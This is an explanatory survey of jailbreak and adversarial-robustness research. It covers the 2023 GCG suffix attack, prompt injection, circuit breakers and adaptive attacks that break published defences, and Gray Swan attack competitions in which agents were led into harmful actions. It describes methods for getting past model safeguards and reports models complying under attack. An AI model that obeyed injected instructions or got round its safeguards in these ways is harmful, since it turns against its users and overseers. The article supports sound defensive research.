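# The research community that studies jailbreaks and adversarial robustness in language models

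## Who studies jailbreaks, and why they think robustness matters

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers train them to decline some requests, such as requests for help building weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Since 2023, a community of researchers, mostly with backgrounds in computer security or machine learning, has studied how often jailbreaks succeed and whether any defence withstands them. They want to measure and improve adversarial robustness, which is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone deliberately searches for inputs that make it fail.

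### Refusals, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. That text includes a good deal of objectionable material, which the model can then reproduce and recombine. In outline, refusal training then involves collecting harmful requests, having people or another model rate possible answers, and adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until a refusal is the most likely answer. This training does not reliably remove the knowledge the model could use to produce a harmful answer.

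Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, give a formal definition. Let M be a model that has had refusal training, and p a harmful request that M would normally refuse. The attacker applies a transformation T to the request and submits T(p) in its place. The jailbreak succeeds if

Judge(M(T(p)), p) = true,

where Judge is a yes-or-no test of whether the response fulfils the intent behind p. Note that the test uses the original request, because the transformation may have altered the wording too much for a comparison. For a harmless case, take a maths tutor for schoolchildren that its maker has set to give hints and never answers. A pupil who gets the answer by passing the exercise off as something other than homework has jailbroken the tutor. A universal jailbreak is one technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests.

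In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against its user's intent. For example, someone might ask an assistant to summarise a page of bread recipes that contains a hidden line asking for all summaries in rhyme, and the injection works if the summary rhymes. Real attackers try to steal private data, delete files or send unauthorised emails (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*), whereas jailbreaks usually aim at content that could harm the public. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that success is often easier to establish for an injection. Researchers can check whether an email was sent, but they have no formal definition of a "harmful" answer.

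### From altered images to language models

Many of the field's habits date from research on image classifiers. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, gave a standard example in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI alignment researchers. A classifier labels a photograph as a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a change to the pixels that people can hardly see, it labels the photograph as guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini granted that nobody needs to fear this particular error, but he took it as a sign of something fundamental about machine learning models.

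Finding such a picture is an optimisation problem. To train a classifier f, a developer adjusts its parameters so as to reduce a loss L, a number that is large when the answer is wrong. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the picture x, looking for a small change δ that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with no pixel changing by more than 8/255,

where y is the correct label and 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, is a typical limit. The mathematical procedure that trained the model also solves this problem, cheaply and far better than a person could. Checking a defence should therefore have been easy. Yet by Carlini's count researchers wrote some 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress, and simple attacks regularly broke defences from leading conferences. The rule that the field drew from this record is to judge a defence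 by an adaptive attack, meaning one that the attacker designs or tunes against that particular defence. A static test, which reuses a fixed list of known attacks, gives little information about an opponent who can study the defence and respond.

Language models made this harder. Text comes in discrete units, so an attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount. There is also no agreed limit on how much the attacker may change the input, since a harmful answer is unwelcome whatever the input looked like. Automated searches are slow and take a lot of computing power, and Nasr and colleagues report that expert humans routinely outperform them through creative trial and error. Most new attacks in the rest of computer security also come from human ingenuity. The success of human attackers helps explain why this research community includes people without academic posts.

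### The people and where they meet

The best-known early paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, came from Carnegie Mellon University in July 2023. Andy Zou, a doctoral student, wrote it with Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson. They computed a suffix (a string of characters that an attacker adds to the end of a request) that worked on many requests and carried over, with very uneven success, from small open models to commercial chatbots. According to Carnegie Mellon's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the group had not set out to attack commercial systems. Wang decided to try ChatGPT while they were discussing results on a model from Meta, and they were surprised that the attack worked. Fredrikson, who had found related weaknesses in image classifiers in 2020, now also heads Gray Swan AI, a company he co-founded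 that runs prize competitions for breaking AI systems.

Carlini spent seven years at Google, the later ones at Google DeepMind, and moved to Anthropic in March 2025. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he wrote that DeepMind's leadership had made it steadily harder to get security papers approved, and that he thinks research on flaws in machine learning "should be open by default". Florian Tramèr, who often writes papers with him, works at ETH Zurich. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that Adam Gleave and others founded in 2022, does research and organises meetings. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the safeguards of leading companies' models. Independent jailbreakers enter the public competitions and publish their successes on social media, often under pseudonyms.

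These groups overlap a good deal. *The Attacker Moves Second* has 14 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, academics from two universities, and organisers of HackAPrompt, a public attack competition. Such collaborations combine skills that no single group has, but they also mean that many of the people who judge safeguards work for firms that sell them.

New results usually appear first on arXiv, a free online archive of papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Conference presentations come later, at machine-learning venues such as NeurIPS and ICML and security venues such as USENIX Security and IEEE SaTML. Nasr and colleagues posted their paper in October 2025 and presented it at USENIX Security in 2026; the *Position* paper took from February 2025 to the summer of 2026 to reach ICML. Researchers also meet at specialist workshops. FAR.AI held its first Alignment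 Workshop a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and these meetings bring together security researchers and people who worry about AI systems with aims of their own.

### Why a fragile safeguard matters

The simplest argument for robustness concerns misuse. Safeguards against weapons advice exist because of the few people who want it, and those people have reason to rephrase a refused request. A safeguard that stops only direct questions mostly stops people who were never a danger. In 2023 Fredrikson thought the direct harm from a chatbot's objectionable text might not be especially severe, but he was concerned that attackers could hijack systems that act without human supervision. That concern has since become more concrete. In a September 2026 CyberScoop interview, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, he discussed a benchmark on which models refused harmful requests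 in text but complied once they had tools to act with. Carlini has made a commercial argument. In remarks quoted by the University of Edinburgh, he says companies will not be able to deploy models as widely as they would like while it is trivial to make them misbehave.

Jailbreaks also matter because of what they may reveal about training. In his talk, Carlini described models that look aligned in ordinary use, whereas people want models that are aligned even in the worst case. If rewording a request brings back behaviour that training had suppressed, training may have tied the refusal to surface features of the request. He also argued that attackers are worth considering even if none are expected, because a failure that an attacker searches for and cannot find is unlikely to occur by chance.

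Gleave made the broadest version of the argument in March 2023, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. The essay argues that most plans for aligning a powerful AI system use weaker "helper" systems to train or check it. A common helper is a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. The main system learns to increase that predicted rating, so if the reward model has exploitable errors, training pushes the main system to exploit them. Gleave rates the risk of exploitation as high for training on a learned reward and for schemes in which AI helps people supervise AI. The rating is low to medium for imitation of human examples and for tools that only audit a system, because the main system gains less by fooling the helper in those cases. Gleave acknowledges that these ratings are subjective.

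Helpers may not become robust as they become more capable, and Gleave's evidence for this comes from the board game Go. He and his colleagues trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The adversary beat it in 97% of games. They had chosen Go because they expected its programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since these are designed above all to hold out against an opponent. Gleave concedes that the result may not generalise, and says that an exploitable main system would not necessarily be dangerous if it were otherwise aligned. On this argument, a jailbroken chatbot matters mainly as a warning about models used as overseers. The argument is also weaker where single errors do little harm and people can correct the helper as they go, although Gleave doubts that they could always correct it fast enough.

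### Disagreement about the remedy

Researchers who agree that robustness matters still disagree about what to do. The 2023 suffix paper expressed doubt about after-the-fact repair of models that can already generate harmful content. It noted that hardly anyone uses the best defences for image classifiers in practice, because they need too much computation, lower accuracy on ordinary pictures and stop only a narrow class of attacks. It called for "rigorous wholesale alternatives". Gleave's essay favours fault tolerance, meaning alignment methods that still work when some of their components are exploitable, because few people work on it, while robustness has had a decade of attention and made modest progress. Carlini advised the alignment researchers to pick problems they can solve without also having to solve adversarial examples.

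Developers of defences have mostly continued to repair models. Xu and colleagues found that one of the most common defences is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. Fine-tuning is attractive because it adds little to the cost of each use, though it must be repeated for every new model. They also found that work on defences lags far behind work on attacks, in part because an attacker needs to find only one weakness.

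Researchers also disagree about whether any of this amounts to progress. Many point out that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of the average case, but answer that worst-case security has barely improved. Where the aim is scientific understanding, they want researchers to work on smaller problems with exact definitions, such as the 8/255 limit once provided. They are wary of the companies' preference for stacking several defences and keeping the details private. They grant that this protects users, but it also prevents outsiders from testing the defences rigorously. On their account, it seems to me, this makes it hard to tell a strong system from one that only appears strong because its details are hidden.

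### Objections and replies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024) that a model cannot be safe in itself, because the danger of an output depends on context the model lacks. The harmful part of a phishing email is the web page or attachment behind it, which the model never sees, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. An attacker can therefore get one written without a jailbreak. Narayanan and Kapoor would place the main defences where the harm occurs, for example in email scanners. At that time they considered jailbreaks potentially fixable. A year later, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they described training models to refuse misuse as "extremely brittle" and the limitation as inherent, though they allowed that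 such training somewhat hinders casual offenders.

Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that the skill lies in choosing between them. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used, and say that their argument applies less strongly to prompt injection. Moving a defence out of the model does not always avoid the problem, because many downstream defences are classifiers, which can also be attacked. Spam filters were among the earliest targets of adversarial machine learning. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for projects that an attacker can split into innocent-looking questions, because even perfectly robust refusals would do little to stop them.

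A more practical objection concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Users can remove these models' refusals by further training, without needing a jailbreak. Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* concludes that guardrails are modestly effective on models that a company hosts, but that sophisticated users can turn to open ones. Kapoor and Narayanan made this a central point in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that if open models trail the best closed ones by only months, governments should use those months to strengthen hospitals, power grids and the screening of DNA orders. This still leaves a role for robust safeguards on hosted models, because the delay helps only if those safeguards hold during it. Gleave drew a different lesson in *San Diego Alignment Workshop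 2025 Opening Remarks*, saying that the world is only as safe as its least safe model, and that researchers should make safety techniques so effective that developers gain a competitive advantage by adopting them.

The remaining objection is that resisting misuse and having good aims are different problems. A jailbroken model does what its user wants, while the fear about a model's own aims is that it will do what no user wants. A model could resist every jailbreak and still have that fault. A forum post, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, argues that jailbreaks are also evidence about a model's aims, because models under attack seem to know the rule and break it anyway. That evidence is suggestive at best, since a model can state a rule correctly in one context and fail to apply it in another without any aim behind the difference.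 Carlini's worst-case argument links the two problems more firmly, but only in one direction. Withstanding a determined attacker would be good evidence that a model will not fail by accident, but giving way to one shows only that the failure is possible, not how often it would happen without an attacker.

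## Laboratory tests of models and published defences

Most of the evidence about jailbreaks comes from experiments in which researchers choose the model, the requests and the attacker's resources. The current line of experiments began in 2023 with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, in which an automated search found suffixes that made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

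### The 2023 attack and its transfer between models

The paper tested the search on open-weight models, mainly a small chatbot called Vicuna. With a separate search for each request, Vicuna attempted 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. A single text fitted to 25 behaviours also worked on 98% of the behaviours held back for testing.

They then tried their texts on commercial models that the search had not used. The paper's introduction gives attack success rates (the share of behaviours for which the attack worked) of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% for Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% for Claude. In the detailed results, the rate is 86.6% for GPT-3.5 but only 46.9% for GPT-4, and the 2.1% is for Claude 2, whereas an earlier Claude model complied with 47.9%. These rates count a behaviour as a success if any one of four texts worked. A single short text reached at most 47.4% on GPT-3.5 and 34.5% on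 GPT-4, compared with 1.8% and 8.0% for simply asking.

The transfer surprised people because the search had fitted the text to particular models, and much of it read like random words. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later account of the work by Zou, Wang and colleagues, still describes the reasons as not fully understood. The original paper offered a partial explanation. Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT's answers, which made it partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks on image classifiers were already known to transfer well between a model and its copies. This fits the high rate for GPT-3.5 and the low one for Claude 2, but it does not obviously explain the 66% for PaLM-2. A statistical study, *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), found that texts which shifted a model's internal state further were more likely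 to transfer. This helps predict which texts will transfer but does not explain why separately trained models share the weakness.

Before publication, the authors told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the method. The authors expected some of the exact texts to stop working. They published the method in full because it was simple and resembled earlier work, and because they thought any dedicated team would have found it before long.

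Such texts now transfer poorly to leading models. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted the 2023 method, GCG, to prompt injection and tested it in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which software checks whether an AI assistant has taken an unauthorised action. GCG succeeded in 24.1% of attempts on a small open-weight model, but its injections did not transfer to GPT-5. Another method, in which a language model repeatedly revises its attack based on the target's behaviour, succeeded in 45.2% of attempts on the small model and about 5% on GPT-5. Attackers who can run the search directly on a model still do better. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports successful attacks on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

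Xu and colleagues compared how well ten models released between 2023 and 2025 resisted jailbreaks. One adaptive attack worked on more than 90% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 and three small open-weight models, but on at most 5% of those to o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. It also worked on 99% of requests to DeepSeek-v3 and 95% of those to Qwen3-235B, so recent models are not all resistant. A low success rate for one attack is also weak evidence that a model will resist others. Under another attack in the same study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with 79.5% of requests.

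### Why the attacker should know the defence

The rule of judging a defence by an adaptive attack is based on the assumption that the attacker knows how the defence works. Cryptographers have long assumed the same about ciphers. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the principle that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key becomes public.

Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the error. A defence can make the gradient useless, for example by processing the picture in a random way, so that the attack fails although pictures that fool the classifier still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading conference, all of which claimed to withstand an attacker with full access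 to the model. Seven of them in effect only hid the gradient. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits on pixel changes that each defence's own paper had set.

One of the two remaining defences was adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training process. In the notation used earlier for images, the developer chooses the classifier's parameters θ to

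minimise the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

At each step, the inner part searches for the input change δ that most damages the current classifier's performance, and the outer part adjusts the classifier to reduce that damage. The classifier kept 47% accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images. This is far from secure, but several of the broken defences had fallen to 0%.

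Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test is faulty. One is that an attacker who cannot see inside the model does better than one who can. Another is that an attack with no limit on its changes has a success rate below 100%. An attacker who can replace the whole picture should always be able to change the label, so a lower rate means the attack was working badly. Carlini and colleagues later wrote a guide to testing defences properly, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019).

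In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and two co-authors broke thirteen published defences whose designers had tried to test them adaptively. The designers' attacks had been too weak or had missed the part of the defence that mattered. No standard procedure can rule out such mistakes, because the tester has to work out afresh what each defence depends on. A defence that survives every experiment may still fail, because an attacker needs only one weakness.

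### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence for language models called circuit breakers. The group, which included three researchers who had worked on the 2023 attack, reasoned that refusal training mainly affects whether a model starts to answer, and that the internal states that produce harmful text are still available once an attacker gets past the refusal. Attackers can phrase a request in endless ways, but the harmful output has to pass through those states, so the group trained the model to divert them.

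The training uses two collections of text. One contains harmful answers, and the other contains ordinary conversations and, for models that already refuse, examples of correct refusals. Let h(x) be the original model's internal state as it processes a text x (a long list of numbers), and h′(x) the state of the model in training. For a harmful text x_s and a harmless text x_r, the loss is

L = c_s · max(0, cos(h′(x_s), h(x_s))) + c_r · ‖h′(x_r) − h(x_r)‖.

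The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Reducing the first term therefore turns the model's state on harmful text away from the original one until the two are at right angles, at which point the max stops it from turning further. The second term is the distance between the old and new states on harmless text, and it penalises any change there. The weights shift during training. At step t of T,

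c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T,

where α is a constant. Training starts almost entirely on the diversion and ends with equal weight on both aims. If it works, a model that begins a harmful answer loses the thread and produces nonsense or stops.

In the original tests, circuit breakers reduced the average success rate of harmful requests from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3. These averages covered ten test conditions, including direct requests and the 2023 attack. Scores on ordinary tasks fell by less than 1%. Against an adversarially trained version of Mistral, the attack used in training succeeded on 7.8% of requests, but another attack succeeded on 68.7%. Circuit breakers also increased the share of harmless requests that Llama 3 refused, from 2.2% to 6.2%. Zou and colleagues limited their claim to conversations with a single request and reply.

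The tests included an attacker who alters the numerical form of the input directly, without having to find actual words. The reported success rates of only 15.7% and 9.6% should have raised suspicion, because this attacker is close to the unlimited attacker of the image research, who should always win. A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made three simple changes to the test and obtained 100% on both models. Two improvements to the search raised the rates to between 50% and 60%. The third change, which raised them to 100%, was to generate 20 answers to each request and count a success if any of them was harmful. This gives higher success rates than testing one answer per request, though a real attacker can also try again.

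Schwinn and Geisler cautioned that only someone who runs the model on their own machine can alter inputs in this way, so the result matters mostly for open-weight models. The same attack also succeeded every time against several undefended models. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues provided stronger evidence against the defence, using attacks made of ordinary text that also reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The defence still helps somewhat against attacks that were not tuned to it. Xu and colleagues found that it cut the success of such attacks by between 23% and 100%, depending on the attack and the model, with almost no run-time overhead.

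### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including circuit breakers, in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They used four kinds of attacker: a method that follows gradients, a language model that learns from trial and error, a search that repeatedly varies and selects attacks, and more than 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, they chose the automated attack they thought most likely to work. The original papers on most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

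| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Make the user's task more prominent, or add a tuned safety instruction | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 96–98% |
| Further training | Train the model on attacks or harmful outputs | Circuit breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Filters | A separate model blocks text that it classes as unsafe | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
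| Hidden checks | Test the model in a way the attacker is not supposed to know | MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design; Data Sentinel: every case tested |

Readers cannot use the table to rank the defences, because the authors evaluated each defence with its original test, and those tests differ. Comparing two tests of the same defence is more useful, because it shows how much a fixed test can overstate the protection. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are both meant to prevent prompt injections. Against them, the fixed list of injections that comes with AgentDojo succeeded in as few as 1% of cases. When the authors let their search for injections adapt to the defences, it succeeded in more than 95%.

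The fixed attacks worked on an earlier system, and a defence can learn to stop all of them while remaining open to other attacks. In this case, the authors saw no measurable difference in which kinds of attack worked with and without the prompting defences. They compare this to image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed and only adversarial training, with new attacks at every step, gave meaningful protection.

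In direct comparisons, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants succeeded every time. The human result combines the efforts of hundreds of people, so a typical participant may not have been better than the program. Still, an automated attack can fail against a defence that people can break, which is one reason for public contests such as those run by Gray Swan.

### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

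All these percentages depend on which answers count as successful attacks. Rando and colleagues argue that language models have made this much harder to decide. Anyone can see the mistake when a classifier labels a cat as guacamole, but a person without specialist knowledge may be unable to tell whether a chatbot's instructions for a weapon would work. Researchers therefore usually use another language model to judge the answers, and many of these judges classify anything other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless or useless.

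Errors of this kind make attacks look stronger than they are. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* found that scoring an answer by its opening words consistently gave higher success rates than assessing its meaning. Other errors favour the defender. If a defence includes a filter that resembles the judge, it can score almost perfectly and still let through whatever the judge misses. A model that refuses everything also gets a perfect score, so a test has to measure usefulness as well. Rando and colleagues point out that usefulness is also hard to define for a system that people use for almost anything.

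Scoring errors probably do not explain the failures described above. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, and Schwinn and Geisler checked samples of theirs. AgentDojo avoids the problem because its software checks what the assistant did. Small differences between published jailbreak rates are much less reliable, particularly for commercial models, which companies may update without announcing it.

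Some researchers think jailbreaks should be an easier problem than adversarial images, because a chatbot could simply never give instructions for explosives, whereas an image classifier must still recognise real guacamole. Rando and colleagues reply that a chatbot can give away the same knowledge in many forms, including answers to a series of harmless questions. They have also become more pessimistic, or at least blunter. A 2025 workshop version of their paper was called *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, and in the title of the 2026 version they write that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress".

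### What it costs to break a defence

Safeguards that fail in these studies may still be useful in practice. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to learn whether each defence could be broken, and that how hard it was to break was a separate question. They deliberately gave their attackers ample computing power, because they do not consider a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day. This is a sensible standard for finding flaws, but a company choosing safeguards also needs to know how much money, time and skill an attack takes, and whether it would notice the attempt.

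The researchers also tested the defences mostly one at a time. They report that their attacks got past combinations of filters too, so stacking filters evidently does not solve the problem. However, their search received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a deployed service need not reveal. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. The experiments do not show how much effort it would take to defeat a company's whole system, which combines safety classifiers with refusal training and account monitoring.

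A few studies have begun to measure how much effort an attack takes. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) re-tested a defence that looks for signs of harmful content and of jailbreaking in a model's internal states. Its designers had reported 0% success even for an attack modified to evade it, but a better-designed attack got past the detector and succeeded on up to 53.4% of harmful requests. Derya and Sunar then built a detector that compares internal states at several stages of the model's processing, and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. Their best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. If that result holds up, a company could use it to estimate how much more computation an attacker would need. But the same two people designed the defence and the attack on it, and given the history of circuit breakers, it seems wise to wait until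 someone else has tried to break it.

Budgets can also distort comparisons between models. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes training a language model to write prompt injections against GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model. Before training, at least one of ten attempts succeeded on 6.1% of tasks; after training, the figure was 45.0%. The researchers could not afford to repeat the training against GPT-5.6-Sol, a more robust and more expensive model in the same family, so they only tested it with the attacker trained on Terra, which reached 7.3%. Sol may well be much harder to attack, but Terra also looked safe, at about 6%, before the attacker was trained against it.

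Devising attacks may also soon require less expertise. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and the researchers argue that defences should, at a minimum, be tested against automated attacks of this kind.

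## Public attack competitions, bug bounties and disclosure rules

People still find attacks that programs miss, as they did in the contest in Nasr and colleagues' study. A laboratory can employ only a few people to look for these attacks, but a public competition can attract hundreds or thousands, and the organiser pays only those who do well.

### Gray Swan and its Arena

Most published contest results come from Gray Swan AI, the Pittsburgh company that Fredrikson runs. He founded it with Kolter and Zou, two of his co-authors on the 2023 suffix paper. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reports a $40 million funding round and describes two products: Shade, which automatically attacks a customer's AI system, and Cygnal, which monitors and protects a system in use. The company runs its prize competitions on a website called the Arena. By early December 2026 it had held 19 competitions, tested 147 models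 and paid out more than $1 million, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its test results.

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* gives the rules of a large 2025 contest, which show how the Arena works. Gray Swan sets a list of target behaviours, such as getting a homework helper to do a pupil's whole assignment. Competitors see the models only under code names, and trying to identify one can lead to disqualification. An AI judge tells them at once whether an attack has worked, and they can appeal to human experts. Each competitor can score only once for each behaviour on each model. Half of the prize money went to the people with the most successes, and much of the rest was shared out per success or went to the first person to break a model on every behaviour. Gray Swan also set aside $10,000 for false positives (harmless requests that a model refused),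 which helps expose models that look safe because they refuse too much.

AI companies sponsor the contests and receive attacks that they can use to test and train their next models. Gray Swan's sales material, *Test Safety at Scale*, adds that sponsors can cite the findings in safety reports and regulatory filings. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use contest data to improve its own security tests. Competitors can also find work through the contests. Gray Swan (2025) said that it had hired more than ten of them as contractors, and the ten best in the 2025 contest got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute.

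### The 2025 agent challenge

The first contest, in autumn 2024, was mostly about chatbots and had 631 participants, by Gray Swan's count. In an interview for *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Fredrikson recalled that competitors jailbroke some open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever competitors could usually jailbreak them within about a day.

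The 2025 contest ran from March 8 to April 6, with $171,800 in prizes and the UK AI Security Institute as main sponsor and judging partner. It tested agents, which are models that use tools to take actions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 44 target behaviours in simulated settings such as finance, healthcare and customer support. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and about 62,000 attempts succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every behaviour.

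Gray Swan (2025) published the percentage of attack attempts that succeeded against each model. The lowest rate was 1.47%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on, and the highest was 6.49%, for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Among named models from companies other than Anthropic, which makes Claude, OpenAI's GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 2.41%. Seven models stayed anonymous at their developers' request, and all seven ranked between ninth and eighteenth. There may be an innocent reason for this, since several models in the contest had not yet been released, but a ranking is less useful to customers if companies can remain anonymous when their models get mediocre results.

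Prompt injections worked far more often than attacks typed directly into the chat, with average success rates of 27.1% and 5.7%. These averages must have been calculated differently from the per-attempt rates above, because the combined average is 12.7%, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%. The comparison between the two kinds of attack is probably more reliable than either number.

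### Contests on prompt injection

Gray Swan then held a contest on prompt injection alone. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The scenarios covered agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. An attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action without giving the user any sign of it in its final answer. Software checked the action in most scenarios, and a language model scored the answer.

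Competitors made 8,648 successful attempts, with at least one against each of the 13 models. The success rate per attempt was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.8% for Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Competitors broke Gemini on all 37 behaviours in the final results and Opus on 13. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini and Kimi had similar scores on a difficult science test despite their different attack success rates, and across all the models the link between such scores and robustness was weak and not statistically significant.

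The fall in the best model's attack success rate from 1.47% to 0.5% is not a reliable measure of a year's progress, because the scenarios and the definition of success had both changed. Models such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1–3% of attempts, and many of those attempts would have counted as successes if the answer had also met the other conditions.

The researchers also retried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The attacks that had broken Opus worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, while none that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus. Given these results, the researchers published 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed against every closed model, gave each company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full data only to the British and American government institutes.

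Gray Swan has since repeated the contest several times, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In October 2026 it opened its largest yet, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Competitors attacked agent systems of the kind that companies deploy, with new scenarios each week until November 2. Fredrikson told Kahn that models have become substantially more robust since 2024, and that fewer people are now able and willing to attack them, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill. The top competitor on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. If the pool of skilled attackers shrinks, success rates could fall even if the models haven't improved, so comparisons between years call for caution.

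### From one attempt to many

A success rate of a few per cent sounds low, but an attacker can usually try again. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At the 2025 average success rate of p = 0.034 per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 50% after 20 independent attempts and 97% after 100. At the 0.5% rate for Claude Opus 4.5, it is still about 39% after 100.

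Real attempts are not independent, so estimates that assume independence can be too high or too low. The average hides large differences between attackers. If half of them succeeded on 6.8% of attempts and the other half never succeeded, the average would still be 3.4%, but only about half would have succeeded at least once after 100 attempts. Differences between models and between target behaviours have the same effect. Attackers also repeat themselves, and trying 100 versions of a bad idea teaches them little more than trying it once.

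Participants in attack competitions learn from failed attempts and reuse attacks that work. In the contest on prompt injection, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked on 21 scenarios and nine models. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates from their data, but still counted attacks that differed by a few words separately. They report a 95% confidence interval of 4.68–4.96% for the success rate against tool-using agents. That is about as narrow as it would be if the attempts were independent, so the true uncertainty must be larger. Repetition also matters to developers who train on such data. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times.

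The 2025 leaderboard gives a better idea of what a persistent expert can do. With 22 models and 44 behaviours, there were at most 968 combinations to break, and five people each broke 924 of them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also reports a test that reused 4,700 of the best attacks. A single query produced a violation on 20–60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries brought most models close to 100%. Because these attacks had already worked on something, the result is a poor guide to what a beginner could do and is more relevant to someone who can obtain a collection of attacks from others.

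### What the success rates leave out

Contests can find weaknesses that static tests miss. CAISI considers this especially useful for models that already resist known attacks. Contests also allow a fairer comparison between companies than most laboratory studies, because competitors do not know which model they are attacking, although they can still spend more effort on one model than another.

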